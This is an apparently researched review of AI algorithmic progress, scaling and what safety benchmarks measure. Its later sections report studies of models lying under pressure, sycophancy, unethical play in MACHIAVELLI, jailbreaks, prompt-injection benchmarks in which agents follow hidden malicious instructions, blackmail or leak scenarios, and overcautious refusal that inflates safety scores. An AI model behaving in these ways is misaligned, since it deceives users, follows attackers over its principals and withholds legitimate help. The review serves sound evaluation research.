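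Falling prices for running models may be independent evidence that training needs less compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) studied the cost of running a model of a given quality, not the cost of training one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) splits the yearly decline in these prices into about 1.3-fold from hardware and 3-fold from algorithms, and treats the second figure as agreeing with the threefold fall in training compute. The match may be a coincidence, because a company can lower the price of running a good model by training an enormous model and distilling it into a small one, even if nobody has learned to train more efficiently.

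### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small transformer, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern design would be 21.7 times as efficient as the older LSTM, but when the researchers tested the changes together, the gain was only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

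To see how the gains changed with compute, the researchers trained LSTMs, modern transformers and a "retro" transformer without four of the later improvements, at sizes from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. As compute grew, the modern and retro transformers improved at nearly the same rate, so the four improvements reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every scale tested. The LSTMs improved more slowly, and their disadvantage reached about 77-fold when the researchers extrapolated the curves to 2017 training budgets.

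A second change, from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's recipe for dividing compute between parameters and data, also mattered more at large scale. The two recipes work about equally well in the small runs Kaplan studied, but diverge as runs get larger.

At a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, moving from LSTMs to transformers would cut the compute needed for the same capability 352-fold, a better balance of parameters and data would cut it 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. Together, these cut it about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The first two changes account for 88% of this on a log scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total reduction might be only 20-fold (about 1.3-fold a year), which is less than the gain from better hardware over a decade.

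If this is right, the measured rate depends on the baseline. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs. The same series is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so its measured annual gain against that baseline is zero.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much efficiency would have improved if training runs had not grown. Using figures through 2025 from the same research, it puts the total efficiency gain since 2017 at 21,400-fold with the actual growth in compute, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. With compute held fixed, efficiency doubles about every 13 months rather than about every 7, and most of the gain still comes from a single change, the switch to transformers. Forethought also thinks Gundlach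 and colleagues may have understated the effect of scale, because they treated mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain. Two other studies put that gain at 7-fold and 20-fold in larger runs and found that it grows with compute.

The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, but the conclusions concern models trained with at least 100,000 times as much compute, so small errors in the measured slopes become large ones. Researchers have also spent far less effort on tuning LSTMs at scale than on tuning transformers. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho accepts that dependence on scale is probably an important part of the explanation, but he does not consider the case settled. He points out that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale dependence does.

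More recent experiments at larger scale give the idea some support. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports several differences between network designs that show up in models with 8 billion parameters but are nearly invisible in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, a common size for academic work. One of its 8-billion-parameter models matched Llama-3.1-8B with about a fifteenth of the training compute, measured as parameters times tokens. The two models are 28 months apart, so the compute needed fell roughly threefold per year.

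### Better algorithms or better data?

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the term "algorithmic progress" lumps together different things. He estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from a well-tuned transformer, add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. His other categories are techniques that let models read longer texts, engineering that makes better use of particular chips, better data, and new kinds of training such as reinforcement learning. The last of these made models more useful in ways that a compute multiplier doesn't capture well.

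Byrnes argues that engineering gains can't compound forever, because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity. These gains can also be counted twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, drops to 40% because of the added complexity, and then returns to 60%. It might record that recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but someone who had already counted the new chips as extra compute would be counting the same gain twice. Byrnes suspects that this explains part of a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year.

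As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It cost $73 to train, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. He suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8. The split is a guess, and Byrnes says he is not an expert on training these models. Still, it shows how training costs can fall dramatically without a dramatic improvement in algorithms.

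Patel and Han (2026) tested the role of data directly in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took an open training recipe and a public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Switching from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 versions of both cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. This is well below the product of the two separate gains because they overlapped.

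That is about half the usual threefold estimate, and Patel and Han think their runs may have been too small to show many of the gains. But removing poor text from the training data could help small models more, because they have little capacity, while large models may do better with more text of mixed quality. So whether large or small models gain more probably depends on the kind of progress.

### What this means for prediction

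If progress depends on scale, the regression of scores on compute and date needs the term that multiplies the two:

score = a + b × x + c × t + d × x × t

Here x is log10(compute) relative to a starting level, t is years since the start, and d is the coefficient of their interaction. If d is zero, a year of progress has the same effect as multiplying training compute by 10^(c/b), whatever the model's compute. Otherwise, the factor is 10^((c + d × x)/(b + d × t)), which depends on the model's compute. Suppose b is 10, c is 2, d is 1, and x is measured relative to 10^23 FLOP. At the start date, a year of progress is then equivalent to 1.6 times as much compute for a model trained with 10^23 FLOP, and 3.2 times as much for one trained with 10^26. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes the same effect as a change in the exponent of the scaling law.

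Applying one rate of progress to models of every size can cause large errors. If we spread Gundlach and colleagues' totals evenly over the years, five years of progress is about 40-fold at 2023 compute budgets and about 4-fold at 10^16 FLOP. An average across many sizes, such as the 7.5-fold gain estimated from 809 models, may not describe the largest or smallest models.

Small models may still improve quickly. Gundlach and colleagues studied loss and left out both post-training and training on a stronger model's outputs. Today's small models benefit from both methods, which is probably why Scher found such fast catch-up. Small models' progress may depend on scale indirectly, through the large models whose outputs they train on.

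The usual yearly rate for the largest models includes gains that come from scale, so it would probably be too high if a chip shortage or a legal cap stopped training runs from growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them, so capability eventually stops rising if compute stops growing. The real effect is probably weaker.

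## Does scale or release date better explain capability scores?

Training compute explains more of the differences in capability scores than release date does, at least for models released before reasoning models were common. The largest study of the question is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, in which Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that compute matters most for the highest-scoring models, and much less for small models that reach a modest score with little compute. On some popular tests, most of the apparent effect of release date comes from newer models being trained more on the kind of question in the test.

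### Compute, date and developer in 809 models

Mertens and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning with ten possible answers per question, and adjusted them for lucky guesses. Their equation was:

log-odds of score = baseline + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The three periods are October 2022 to September 2023, October 2023 to June 2024, and July 2024 to March 2025. Ten well-known companies each have their own developer effect, and the other developers are grouped by the size of their models. The model effect is what the other terms don't explain.

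A tenfold increase in compute would add 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. This would take a model from 20% correct answers to about 35%, or from 50% to about 69%.

At equal compute, models from the last period had log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first. A tenfold increase in compute is worth 0.79 in log-odds, so the methods that spread across the industry were worth about as much as a 7.5-fold increase. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, which makes this roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the usual threefold estimate of algorithmic progress.

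Compute accounts for about 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among the ten companies' models. Shared progress over time accounts for 3% to 10%, depending on the sample, and developer effects for 14% to 34%. In the full sample, 47% of the variation is specific to the individual model, so a regulator who predicted a model's score from its compute, date and developer would often be wrong. Even within one company, after adjusting for compute and period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th.

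Release date explains a small share of the variation in capability scores partly because the models in the sample differ so widely in compute. A model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.5 in log-odds, compared with 0.69 for the whole period effect.

The estimates don't support a constant yearly rate of progress either. The period effect is 0.70 in the second period and 0.69 in the third, so the entire gain appears between the first and second periods. However, the estimates are uncertain enough that there could have been some later improvement.

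The 7.5-fold figure also changes a lot with the sample. Mertens and colleagues ran the same regression on the ten companies' models alone, and on the halves of that group with less and more compute. Applying their conversion to each set of results gives:

| Sample | Models | Log-odds per tenfold compute | Period effect, last against first | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 7.5× |
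| Ten companies | 122 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 2.2× |
| Ten companies, less compute | 61 | 1.10 | 0.26 | 1.7× |
| Ten companies, more compute | 61 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 51× |

In the second and third rows, the period effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The 51-fold figure is high partly because extra compute seems to help the larger models so little. This could mean that progress depends on scale, or it could reflect errors in the compute figures for large models.

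### The best models and the cheapest ones

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. This range is based on their estimates for two models, which are 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last.

These percentages depend on the amount of compute chosen as the baseline. They are consistent with a baseline of about 10^18 FLOP, which is far too little to train a useful model. With a baseline of 10^22 FLOP, compute accounts for 52% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 81% of GPT-4.5's under the same equation.

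The change between two models is more informative because the starting point cancels out. The table shows these changes, in log-odds, for the best models and for the ten companies' cheapest models that score at least 15%. The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Source of change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Cheapest model: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
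| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Among frontier models, the capability score rose from 30% to 85% while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. Based on compute alone, we would expect an even larger rise. GPT-4.5 scored lower than would be expected from its compute, release date and developer.

Among the models trained with the least compute, the score rose only from 17% to 18%, but the compute needed fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. Shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally to this reduction. When smaller developers are included, the compute needed fell nearly 8,000-fold.

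So the two results don't conflict: in this study, frontier progress came mainly from compute, and catch-up progress from better methods.

The frontier result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose compute figure is a third-party estimate. If the true figure were a tenth of that, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1.

Without such estimates, the best model of the last period is DeepSeek V3. Mertens and colleagues attribute 1.5 of its gain in log-odds over Llama 2 70B to compute. They put its compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the 6ND formula gives for all 671 billion of its parameters. But DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so the correct figure is about 10^24.5 FLOP. With that figure, compute would contribute only about 0.5 of a total gain of 1.8. The same error may be why DeepSeek appears to be the least efficient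 of the ten companies.

The 50-fold fall for low-compute models has a similar weakness. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. The recorded compute covers only the imitation training, so a company starting from scratch couldn't reproduce the model with that amount of compute.

### What the sample leaves out

Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models. With those models included, frontier progress appeared less dependent on training compute, although compute remained the largest factor. The sample ends in March 2025, before most reasoning models came out.

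A study that leaves out reasoning models misses much of the recent progress that training compute is least likely to explain. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its capability index rose by 14 points a year, compared with only 6 among non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning were becoming more important.

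Post-training compute is also poorly measured. Mertens and colleagues added fine-tuning tokens when developers disclosed them, but most developers did not. The 6ND formula leaves out the text that a model generates during reinforcement learning. Some of what the equation counts as shared progress or a developer effect may therefore be unrecorded compute.

### Knowledge, mathematics and other skills

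MMLU-Pro is one test, and models' strengths vary. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) summarizes results from many tests, using scores for 77 base models (models without post-training) from 21 families. Three weighted averages of the scores capture about 97% of the variation between models. The first, a measure of general ability, captures nearly 80% by itself. The second mostly reflects mathematics and coding, and the third programming.

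Their scaling law has two steps:

capability = θ × log(compute) + ν

log-odds of score = β1 × capability 1 + β2 × capability 2 + β3 × capability 3 + α

In the first step, θ and ν differ between model families, so some families get more capability from the same compute. Within a family, general ability rises almost linearly with log compute, which explains over 90% of its variation. The second step converts the three capabilities into a score on a new task, using the same weights for every family. Neither step includes the release date, so a later date helps only if newer families use compute more efficiently.

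Ruan and colleagues call these laws observational because they estimate a model's capabilities from its published scores, without training new models or knowing how much compute the existing ones used. They fitted the second step to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. On tasks such as unscrambling words, predictions based on the three capabilities had much smaller errors than those based on training compute. Ruan and colleagues also published forecasts in May 2024 and later checked them against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B, with good results.

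This suggests that a few ordinary test scores predict a model's score on another capability test better than either compute or release date does. But someone has to test the model first, and a regulator deciding which models to test may know only their compute and release dates.

Compute seems to improve some skills more than others. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on their larger, more recent collection, three dimensions again captured about 95% of the variation, but only the first clearly rose with compute.

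Between the start and end of the 2022–2026 data, the estimated best score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, where larger models kept a clear advantage. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, it rose from 3% to 94%, close to the best score at any size. Some of this improvement comes from training models of the same size for longer. But the best mathematics score also rose at equal training compute, mainly among models trained with a lot of compute.

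Post-training may explain much of the difference between the two tests. Zhang and colleagues found that base models come close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro but fall far short of them in mathematics. The MIT results fit this pattern, since Mertens and colleagues' estimate of shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold when they switched from MMLU-Pro to MATH Level 5.

### Practice on the test task

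A newer model can also score higher because its developer trained it on questions like those in the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from cheating, in which the test's own questions leak into the training data. A developer might add question-and-answer examples to the main training run, or choose the mix of training text that gives the best benchmark scores. Developers began to describe such practices in late 2023.

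Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using this equation:

score = r + α × max(0, log(compute) − c0) + θ × N

Here r is the score from random guessing, c0 is the compute at which models start to do better than guessing, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. So θ is the average advantage of a newer model at equal compute. It was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

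The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material and tested them again. The material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap shrank to 0.5 points on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero.

Two further experiments support this explanation. One compared only the older models, before and after fine-tuning. The gaps between the two versions were 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 points on GSM8K, similar to the original gaps between old and new models.

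In the other experiment, the researchers changed the format of the questions. ARC and HellaSwag, which test science and common sense, are normally scored by which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. In that format, newer models had almost no advantage. When the researchers listed the options and had the models pick a letter, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. MMLU normally uses the multiple-choice format, and switching it to the continuation format cut the newer models' lead to 0.8 points. So newer models were much better at multiple-choice questions, but there was little sign that they knew more.

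The explanation works less well on harder tests:

| Test | Newer models' lead at equal compute (points) | Size of gap after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, cut to four answers per question | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Fine-tuning removed only a third of the gap on the standard MMLU-Pro, the test that Mertens and colleagues used, and the rest was statistically significant. The practice questions may have been poor preparation, because most had four possible answers and MMLU-Pro has ten. On a version of MMLU-Pro with four answers per question, fine-tuning removed about two thirds of the gap, and the rest could have been due to chance.

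This could explain the odd timing in the MIT data, where all the shared progress appears between the period ending in September 2023 and the one starting in October 2023, about when developers began training on test tasks more openly. But both studies rely on many of the same openly released models, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

A developer can get a similar benefit just by choosing suitable training text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 500 models, in which researchers selected web documents that resembled the practice questions of ten standard benchmarks. The improvement over a strong existing selection method was equivalent to using 2.1 times as much compute, although models tuned to those benchmarks lost some broader ability. In a study of leaderboard scores, this improvement would appear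 as algorithmic progress.

Reasoning models raise the same problem. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, examined small mathematics models that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. These models scored about 27 points higher on average than their base model. Wang and Heckel then briefly trained every model with reinforcement learning, first on one solved problem and then on the test's questions without the answers, where they rewarded each model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. The gap almost disappeared. Versions distilled from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model kept an advantage, so training on a stronger model's outputs probably taught them something more lasting. Whether the others had learned only the format is unclear, because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems might also teach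 mathematics.

These experiments are good evidence that some leaderboard gains don't reflect gains in underlying ability. Newer models may still be better to use. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B, trained with similar compute to Llama 2 70B, roughly matches it with about a ninth of the parameters, so it is much cheaper to run. The experiments only cover models up to about 10^24 FLOP and June 2024, so they are weak evidence about today's frontier models.

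How much practice matters also depends on what a test is for. Getting better at the multiple-choice format of a chemistry test doesn't make a model more dangerous. But if developers train newer models to find flaws in software, and the models score higher on a hacking test as a result, they really are more dangerous, and release date helps predict that danger.

Low scores for older open-weight models may also be misleading, because anyone can give these models the practice they lack. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the mathematics fine-tuning in these experiments would take about 0.03% of the original training compute.

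## What do safety benchmarks measure, and does scale predict it?

Safety benchmarks measure quite different things, such as whether a model repeats common misconceptions, flatters its users or refuses to help with a crime. Scale predicts scores on some of them very well and on others hardly at all, and on a few, larger models do worse. Training compute generally predicts scores on tests of what a model knows, but often not on tests of what it tends to do.

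### Comparing safety scores with compute

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked many safety benchmarks at once. The title is their word for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Newer models have long since overtaken the 26 chat models they studied, which included Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. Their method had four steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 standard capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread.
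2. They found the first principal component, the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differ most. It captured about 71% of the variation. A model's value on this component is its capability score, for example 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B and −7.56 for the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B.
3. They turned every safety benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model, then calculated the rank correlation between safety scores and capability scores.
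4. They did the same with training compute in place of the capability score, for the 21 models whose compute they could find or estimate with the 6ND formula.

Ren and colleagues give correlations as percentages, so 100% means that two rankings are identical, and they call anything below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%.

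| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with compute | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 83% | 81% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% | 82% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 80% | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 34% | 33% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 3% | 29% |
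| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −32% | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −67% | −67% |

With 21 models, a rank correlation smaller than about 43% in either direction could easily be due to chance. So there is no clear relationship between compute and scores on Discrim-Eval, CrowS-Pairs or MACHIAVELLI. There is one between compute and sycophancy, since models trained with more compute were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

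Ren and colleagues suggest that the difference between ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI is one of knowledge versus propensity (what a model tends to do). ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, while MACHIAVELLI records how it acts in a game where wrongdoing can be rewarded. A model could do well on ETHICS and badly on MACHIAVELLI, just as a person can know that something is wrong and do it anyway.

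Tests of "adversarial robustness", meaning how well a model handles inputs designed to cause mistakes, also give mixed results. Scores on ANLI, a set of reasoning questions chosen because they fooled earlier models, had a correlation of 86% with compute. For AdvGLUE, which adds typos and misleading wording to ordinary language tasks, the correlation was 69%. But resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to do something it would normally refuse, showed no clear correlation with compute. The correlations for three kinds of jailbreak ranged from −9% to −23%, and none was distinguishable from zero.

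The results for hazardous knowledge were among the strongest in the study. The WMDP benchmark asks questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that could help someone build a weapon or attack a network. Because a higher score means less hazardous knowledge, scores correlated negatively with compute, at −91% for biology, −83% for chemistry and −86% for computer security. The larger training runs that improved scores on TruthfulQA also gave models more knowledge that someone could misuse. WMDP measures a dangerous capability, so it makes sense that its results follow scale like those of any other knowledge test.

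Ren and colleagues say that researchers should measure the correlation for each benchmark. They warn strongly against sorting benchmarks into knowledge and tendency by their descriptions and then assuming that scale predicts only the first group. Their results for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, show why. Of two measures that are both supposed to capture calibration, the Brier score, a common one, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on MMLU, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

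The reason is that the Brier score has two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p × (1 − p)

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right when it states that confidence. The first part is the calibration error, and the second part shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model always says it is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time, and another always says 95% and is right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second has a score of about 0.05 (lower is better). A developer could therefore report a better "calibration" score just by training a larger, more accurate model.

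Even within one benchmark, scores on different kinds of questions can correlate differently with capability. BBQ tests for social bias with some questions that lack the information needed to answer them and others that include it. The correlation with capability was −37% for scores on the questions that lack the information. It was 77% for scores on the questions that include it, probably because answering those is mostly reading comprehension.

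*Safetywashing* doesn't include release dates, and its rank correlations don't control for other variables. If the models trained with more compute were also newer, some of the 83% correlation for TruthfulQA could be due to better data or post-training.

### Knowing the truth and telling it

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured models' knowledge separately from their tendency to lie. They first pressured a model to state something false, for instance in a press statement, then asked it neutral questions about the same fact to establish what it believes. A model is accurate if its neutral answer is correct, and it lies if its answer under pressure contradicts its neutral one. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 87% with accuracy and −60% with honesty.

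The second figure may exaggerate how much worse larger models are. The honesty score is the share of cases in which the model doesn't lie, and a model with no consistent belief can't be counted as lying. Small models know less, so they may score higher partly because they have fewer consistent beliefs. Even so, the results are no evidence that more compute makes models honest. The developer may matter more than compute, since Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%.

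The relationship between scale and benchmark scores can also reverse. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they had learned more of the misconceptions in their training text. Even larger models later did better, which produced the strong positive correlation that *Safetywashing* reports. A forecast based on the early models would have wrongly predicted that scores would keep falling with scale.

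Sycophancy may be changing too. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Each model got a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?") and a leading one ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). A sycophantic model should agree more often with the leading version, but newer models tended to agree with the leading version less often than with the neutral one. Within six model families, release order had a rank correlation of −0.50 with the leading wording's effect on agreement.

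This apparent progress depends on the wording. When the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?", release order no longer predicted the effect. When users said they had settled on Luna before asking, 105 of the 106 models agreed more often, by 24 percentage points on average. Parikh argues that newer models are responding to a particular way of asking, so they may have learned to resist one phrase more than to resist flattery. The study also can't separate the effect of release date from that of capability.

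*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plots the average sycophancy of many models against their release dates. It reports a slight rise since 2024, small enough to be due to chance. Given these results, the −67% from 2024 may no longer describe current models.

Scores on some tests of tendency do rise with capability. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 frontier models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including manipulation, sabotage and accepting correction. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others, and a single factor explained 60.2% of the variation. For the 19 models that also had a score on Epoch AI's capability index, this factor had a correlation of 0.72 with capability, so capability can account for about half (0.72² ≈ 0.52) of the variation between those models in general good behaviour.

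One possible explanation is that the companies with the most capable models also spend the most on safety training. Closed models averaged 4.05 out of 5 and open-weight models 3.41, although OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b came seventh. If this explanation is right, capability predicts good behaviour without causing it, and the prediction would fail for a company that trained a very capable model but skipped safety training. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the answers and may have favoured Claude models, which took the top two places. However, Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.84 between its grades and human ratings, and little sign that it favoured its own family.

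*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models acting as agents, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and the models' ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). So even among tests of what models tend to do, safety can correlate strongly with general ability or hardly at all.

### Why an average safety score misleads

If safety were one trait, researchers could average many benchmarks and ask whether scale predicts the result. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested whether it is, using 192 models and eight benchmarks with more than 5,000 prompts. For each prompt, they estimated how likely a model is to give the response that the benchmark rewards:

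P(rewarded response) = σ(a × (θ − b))

This is the equation behind Epoch AI's capability index, applied to single prompts. θ is the model's ability on that benchmark, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is the prompt's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. If θ is one unit above b, the probability is 88% when a is 2 but only 62% when a is 0.5.

A model's "ability" on a safety benchmark can mean its willingness to refuse. Some benchmarks reward refusals, while TruthfulQA rewards truthful answers and OR-Bench-Hard rewards helpful answers to prompts that look harmful but aren't.

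The researchers estimated a separate θ for each model on each benchmark. They then looked for a smaller number of underlying factors, using the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They describe the three as follows:

- Refusal strictness. Models that did well on HarmBench, a test of refusing harmful requests, also did well on two similar benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and AHB. They tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, because strict models also refuse harmless requests.
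- Truthfulness. This factor combines TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer. Its correlation with refusal strictness was 0.01.
- Contextual harm. This combines AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, with a benchmark of health questions. It had a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

The third factor is the least certain. Some statistical criteria supported only two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between two and three. AdvBench and the health benchmark are also the only two that use simple text matching to grade responses, so the grading method may be part of what they share. Do-Not-Answer, which tests refusals, was oddly grouped with TruthfulQA, so a benchmark's name and description are a poor guide to what its scores will track.

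Refusal strictness and truthfulness are almost uncorrelated, so neither compute nor release date can be an excellent predictor of both. If two traits are uncorrelated, the squares of a predictor's correlations with them can't add up to more than 1. Compute's correlation with TruthfulQA was 0.83 in 2024. A predictor that correlates this strongly with truthfulness could have a correlation of at most about 0.56 with refusal strictness in the same models.

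An average score hides all this and can make a useless model look safe. Five of the eight benchmarks contain harmful requests and generally reward refusing them, while only OR-Bench-Hard directly penalises refusing harmless ones. On these six benchmarks, a model that refused everything would score about 100% on five and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of about 83%. A model that correctly refused 80% of the harmful requests and correctly answered 80% of the harmless ones would average 80%, and so would rank as less safe.

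*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 benchmarks for agents and found that 24 measure only safety, without checking whether the model can still do useful work. If developers respond to such benchmarks by making their models refuse more, newer models will appear safer even if they are no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues didn't test whether model size or release date predicts any of the three factors. The models they evaluated range from about 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and they released the responses and scores. Someone could add the release dates, and the sizes of the open-weight models, and test this on a much larger sample than *Safetywashing* had.

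### Agent benchmarks and small samples

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025:

- R-Judge gives a model records of what agents did and asks whether each one is unsafe.
- InjecAgent and AgentDojo hide malicious instructions in material that an agent reads while working, to see whether it follows them.
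- AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks with several steps.

The researchers compared the scores with general knowledge, measured by MMLU and the graduate-level science test GPQA, and not with compute. Whether R-Judge scores follow general knowledge depends on how they are calculated. The rank correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1, the official score; 0.71 for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to unsafe and harmless records; and only 0.16 for specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly labels harmless.

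F1 also has a serious flaw as a measure of judgement. It combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

About 52.7% of the R-Judge records are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

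AgentHarm has a different weakness, because it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Among the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, the small Llama 3.1 8B had the safest AgentHarm score, at 0.89. It also had the lowest specificity on R-Judge, at 0.04, which means it called nearly every harmless record unsafe. It might have refused the AgentHarm tasks, or it might have tried them and failed. If weak models look safe because they fail, safety will seem to decline with scale even when larger models attempt harmful tasks no more often.

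Several of the correlations changed a great deal as Wang and colleagues added models:

| Comparison | Smaller sample | Larger sample |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU and R-Judge specificity | 0.85 (9 models) | 0.16 (20 models) |
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7 models) | 0.02 (18 models) |
| General knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| General knowledge and resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 (21 models) | 0.34 (41 models) |

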